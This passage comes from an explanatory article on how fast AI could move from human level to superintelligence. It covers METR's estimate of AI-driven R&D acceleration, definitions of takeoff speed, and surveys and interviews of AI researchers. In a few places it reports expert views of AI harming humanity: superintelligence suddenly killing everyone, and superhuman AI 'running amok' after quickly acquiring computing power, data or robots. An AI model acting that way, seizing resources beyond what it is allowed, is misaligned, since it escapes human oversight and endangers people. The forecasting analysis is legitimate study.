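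Limited computing power could slow the process even if r is high. Suppose that r is 2, but a doubling of ability speeds up research by only 41% instead of 100%, because the AI has to wait for experiments. Every doubling then takes as long as the last, and ten of them take 2.5 years instead of 10 months. If waiting for experiments keeps research at a constant speed no matter how able the AI becomes, ten doublings take almost 19 years. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so the AI could run more of them on the same chips. This makes the 19-year case look too pessimistic, but it still leaves a wide range of possibilities between 10 months and 19 years.

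### AI research with AI's help

By 2026 there was direct evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement, based on an index of many benchmarks, put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

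The estimate depends on how one analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analysis choices, and 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

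METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this to mean that fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, might be less than a year away. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

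A year would be well within Kruel's longest window and far longer than the other two. But the extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, and a single doubling of pace does not show that it does. The doubling is also not enough to work out r, because Anthropic's people and computers contributed to the progress too, and nobody knows how much ability one point on a benchmark index represents.

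### Whether the starting point has been reached

Kruel's final wording included the phrase "or better, perhaps unevenly". This made roughly professional competence the minimum in every area of general reasoning, from science to programming, so a system's weakest area determines whether it qualifies.

In mathematics and programming, the best models of late 2026 clearly do. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has driven gains in both because a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR originally found that the length of tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, doubled every four months. That is close to the three months assumed in the worked example, although much of the increase came from the work of human teams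 and growing supplies of computing power. In METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

The models were weak at research judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. These results suggest that the models had not quite reached Kruel's starting point by late 2026, even if they could already save researchers a great deal of time by writing code and running experiments. They were close enough that a reader who puts more weight on "roughly" could reasonably disagree. On that reading, the hours and days after such a model first appeared have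 passed without a jump to superintelligence, and the five-year window stays open until about 2031. The lack of a jump would be only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because no developer is known to have let such a model rebuild itself freely.

Legg's account of the process seems to have held up better than most. He suspected that the team that understood a human-level AI would scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would start improving itself only after that. So far people have done the scaling, with increasing help from the models, although they started well before the models were at human level in everything.

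## Later definitions and surveys of takeoff speed

Legg expected people to do the first scaling beyond human level, and later definitions of takeoff speed allow for this. Nick Bostrom, Paul Christiano and Tom Davidson each defined it by how fast things change, without requiring the AI to cause the change by modifying itself. But they chose different changes to measure, so the same takeoff can be slow by one definition and fast by another.

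### Clock time, economic growth and jobs

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarises his classes as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A takeoff of three weeks fits none of these. Kruel's windows of hours and days are both fast. His window of under five years covers all fast takeoffs and some moderate ones, so a high probability for that window alone doesn't show which kind someone expects.

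Bostrom also pictured machine intelligence passing human level before the crossover, his term for the point at which most further improvement comes from the AI itself. His takeoff includes the time between human level and the crossover, but on a strict reading of Kruel's question, a jump that depended on human engineers during that time would not count.

In 2018 Christiano suggested using economic growth instead. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff therefore involves very fast growth before output first doubles in a single year.

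Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that a worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and would have almost as large an effect, so it should arrive and transform the economy first. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, since a worse AI could also improve itself, only more slowly. He thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison with chimpanzees, which are close relatives of humans but have nothing like human technology. He found it weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will try to make each AI as useful as they can.

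AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for doublings that came too suddenly to pass Christiano's test, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual but perhaps not unprecedented. Both cases are weak evidence because the records for those periods are so sparse.

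Yudkowsky thought the test did not capture his view. He thought the economy would most likely grow at about 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone. Other critics objected that AI could pass a point of no return well before growth accelerated, which would make economic output a poor warning sign.

The word "slow" can also mislead. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that Christiano's slow takeoff is really a smooth one, which might even finish at an earlier date. In an example from the discussion of *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1% as much as people did. Total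 output grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, and slight growth in human output would make that a full doubling. A takeoff in which AI goes from 1% to 300% of human output in five years could therefore still count as slow.

In 2023 Davidson, who later co-wrote the Forethought study of returns to AI research, estimated the time from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that this would take about three years and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Kruel's windows start at human-level AI, roughly where Davidson's three-year period ends, so they should be compared with the final year of Davidson's forecast.

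In a hypothetical case, AI can do 20% of jobs by value at the start of 2028, all of them at the start of 2030, and is vastly superhuman at the start of 2033. World output grows by 20% a year from 2029 to 2032 and then doubles in 2033. Bostrom would call the three years from human level to superintelligence a moderate takeoff. Christiano would call the takeoff slow, because output slightly more than doubles over the four years before it doubles in a single year. He would call it fast if growth had stayed at 3% until 2033, even with the same AI on the same dates. Davidson's measure gives two years, from 20% of jobs to all of them, which end before Bostrom's three years begin. Under Kruel's question, the jump from human level to superintelligence is too slow to count as hours or days, and it counts as under five years only if the AI made the improvements itself.

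What people mean by "fast" has also changed. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a classic fast takeoff as one in which AI that fully automates AI research leads to unfathomably superhuman AI within months, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate. In the slow version, the feedback loop also requires machines to take over the physical work behind AI, and the process takes years. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of AI risk expect no takeoff at all, even when they expect AGI soon. People who expect AGI within a year or two also tend to define AGI less demandingly, which makes the takeoff longer because it is measured from an earlier point.

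### Surveys of AI researchers

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, at about the time Kruel was finishing his interviews. They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", would exist at some point. Respondents then gave the probability that, within two years and within 30 years of that point, there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

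| Group | Replies | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| 100 highly cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
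| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies and raised the overall median considerably, to 75%. No other group had a median above 60%. People who choose to work on AGI may know more about it than other researchers, but they are also more likely to have been optimists from the start. The highly cited authors' 5% and 50% are probably a better guide to the views of established AI researchers in general, although only 29 of those authors replied.

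For the two-year window, the mean was 19%, almost twice the median, so a minority must have given much higher figures than the rest. The numerical answers Kruel received were skewed in the same way, but more strongly.

Müller and Bostrom had avoided the phrase "human-level" because it provoked resistance, as Kruel's readers had also noticed. One expert objected to their replacement, writing that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom also later thought they should have explained whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Nilsson's employment test has the same ambiguity.

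AI Impacts ran larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the first, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). High-level machine intelligence now meant that unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much harder standard than competence at most professions. Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after reaching that standard, and 50% for 30 years after. For the two-year question, a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

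In a separate question, respondents estimated the chance of an explosive improvement in technology worldwide. The median estimates were 20% for two years after high-level machine intelligence and 80% for 30 years after. Respondents evidently thought technology could speed up greatly without AI becoming vastly better than people at everything.

A third item presented an argument for an intelligence explosion. According to the argument, once AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors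 on the Future of AI* (2025) that the median answer was "even chance" in both later surveys.

This item and Kruel's question both use a period of less than five years, but a person could accept the argument and still give Kruel a low probability. The argument is about how fast technology advances, not how capable the AI becomes. Accepting it also means agreeing only that the feedback could have this effect.

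The 2022 survey had 738 respondents (17% of those contacted), and the 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues, had 2,778 (15%). Grace and colleagues gave most questions only to random subsets of respondents, so far fewer people answered them. According to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the two-year item on vastly better AI had 213 answers in 2016, 371 in 2022 and 281 in 2023, with a median of 10% each time. The median for the 30-year item rose from 50% to 60% in 2022 and was still 60% in 2023, while the medians for explosive technological improvement did not change.

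Respondents' dates for high-level machine intelligence changed much more. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers seem to expect a takeoff to start 13 years sooner but not to be any faster. This fits the distinction between Kruel's conditional probability and a forecast of dates. Some change in expected speed may be hidden, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can stay at 10% while many individual answers change.

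The wording of the questions could also matter more than these stable medians suggest. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047, but of automating all occupations only by 2116, although the two events sound nearly the same. The respondents' record on dates is also poor. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found a median forecast of about 34 years for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Nine years later, an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a similar competition for school students. This is a good reason to distrust the respondents' dates, but a weaker reason to distrust their views on takeoff speed, which do not depend on when takeoff begins.

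### Interviews with people closer to the question

The 17 AI safety experts interviewed for a study published in 2024 were much more open to a quick jump. Four thought a "hard takeoff" likely and one thought it unlikely. The term meant that AI able to do AI research would lead to human-level AI and then superintelligence within months, days or even hours. The other 12 gave no clear view, so the share of the whole group that expected a hard takeoff is unknown. People who work on AI safety are also more likely than other researchers to find the dangerous scenarios plausible.

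Their reasons and timings varied. David Krueger, an AI researcher, thought it highly plausible that the world would go from largely normal to having superhuman AI running amok in less than a month. The possible causes he gave included self-improvement, international tension leading people to abandon safeguards, and AI systems quickly gaining access to more computing power, data or robots. Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. The interviewer did not ask the doubters for their reasons but guessed that they expected AI to transform the world before it could improve itself rapidly.

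For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building ever better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needed people. This is close to the process Kruel had in mind, but the definition has no time window and includes an AI building a successor instead of changing itself, which his wording left unclear.

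Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder. One researcher at a leading company thought self-improvement was already happening gradually, and that people were wrong to picture it suddenly starting to work one day.

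The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The companies' researchers have more direct experience of recent progress, but Field and colleagues also heard that firm believers tend to join these companies and that investors reward bold claims. Academics face opposite pressures, and one PhD student said that anybody who raised such ideas in academic circles risked being called a crackpot. That makes it more plausible that some researchers who did not answer Kruel were protecting their reputations. The study had 25 participants, many recruited through personal contacts or for their work on the subject, so it is much better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

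### Comparing the results with Kruel's

| Source | Starting point | Process | End point | Time window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, final wording | professional competence at general reasoning, or better | self-modification | vastly superhuman AI | hours, days, under 5 years | 13 of 18 unconditional verdicts sceptical; median of seven figures 1% for 5 years (all wordings) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | most professions, as well as a typical human | any | far better than every human in most professions | 2 years, 30 years | medians 10%, 75% |
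| Grace and colleagues, vastly better AI | every task, better and more cheaply than people | any | vastly better than humans at everything | 2 years, 30 years | medians 10%, 50% in 2016; 10%, 60% in 2022 and 2023 |
| Grace and colleagues, explosive progress | the same | any | dramatically faster technological progress | 2 years, 30 years | medians 20%, 80% in all three surveys |
| Grace and colleagues, explosion argument | AI does nearly all research and development | feedback from better AI | progress over 10 times as fast | under 5 years | median "even chance" in all three surveys |
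| AI safety experts, 2024 | AI able to do AI research | mainly AI research by AI | superintelligence | months, days or hours | 4 likely, 1 unlikely, 12 gave no clear view |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 interviews | AI that contributes to AI research | AI builds better AI | self-sustaining growth in ability | none | 2 of 25 dismissed self-improvement; doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews |

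The questions about vastly better AI are the closest to Kruel's, but they cover different time periods. A median of 10% for two years implies at least 10% for five. A rough five-year estimate can be made by assuming that, after the first two years, a jump that hasn't yet happened is equally likely to happen in each later year. The medians for two and 30 years then give about 22% within five years for Müller and Bostrom and about 17% for the 2023 survey. Both estimates are far above Kruel's median of 1%.

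This gap could exist without anyone having changed their mind, because the later surveys counted superintelligence however it came about, including through human engineers, whereas Kruel counted only self-modification. One of his readers had put the chance of the human-led route several times higher. The starting points also differ. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) notes that AI might reach Kruel's standard of competence in science, mathematics, engineering and programming before it was fully human-level. An AI that already does every task better and more cheaply than people is closer to superintelligence. Kruel's median also rests on only seven answers.

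The later surveys give only an upper limit on the probability of a takeoff within hours or days. Someone who gives a 10% chance of a takeoff within two years might give 9% for a single day, or almost zero. Most of Kruel's respondents who answered with numbers gave very low probabilities for a takeoff within hours. The later surveys are therefore consistent with those answers but don't confirm them.

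The best evidence on whether opinion has changed comes from the three AI Impacts surveys, because they asked similar groups of researchers almost the same questions. Between 2016 and 2023, the typical machine learning researcher's estimate of the chance of a takeoff within two years did not change, and the estimate for 30 years rose only slightly. The higher estimates since Kruel's interviews can therefore be explained by different questions and different respondents. The 2025 interviews are weak evidence that researchers now take self-improvement more seriously. Wang and Uther had both doubted that it was possible, and few people in the later group did, but Field and colleagues deliberately looked for people who had worked on the subject, while Kruel wrote to many who had probably never thought about it before.
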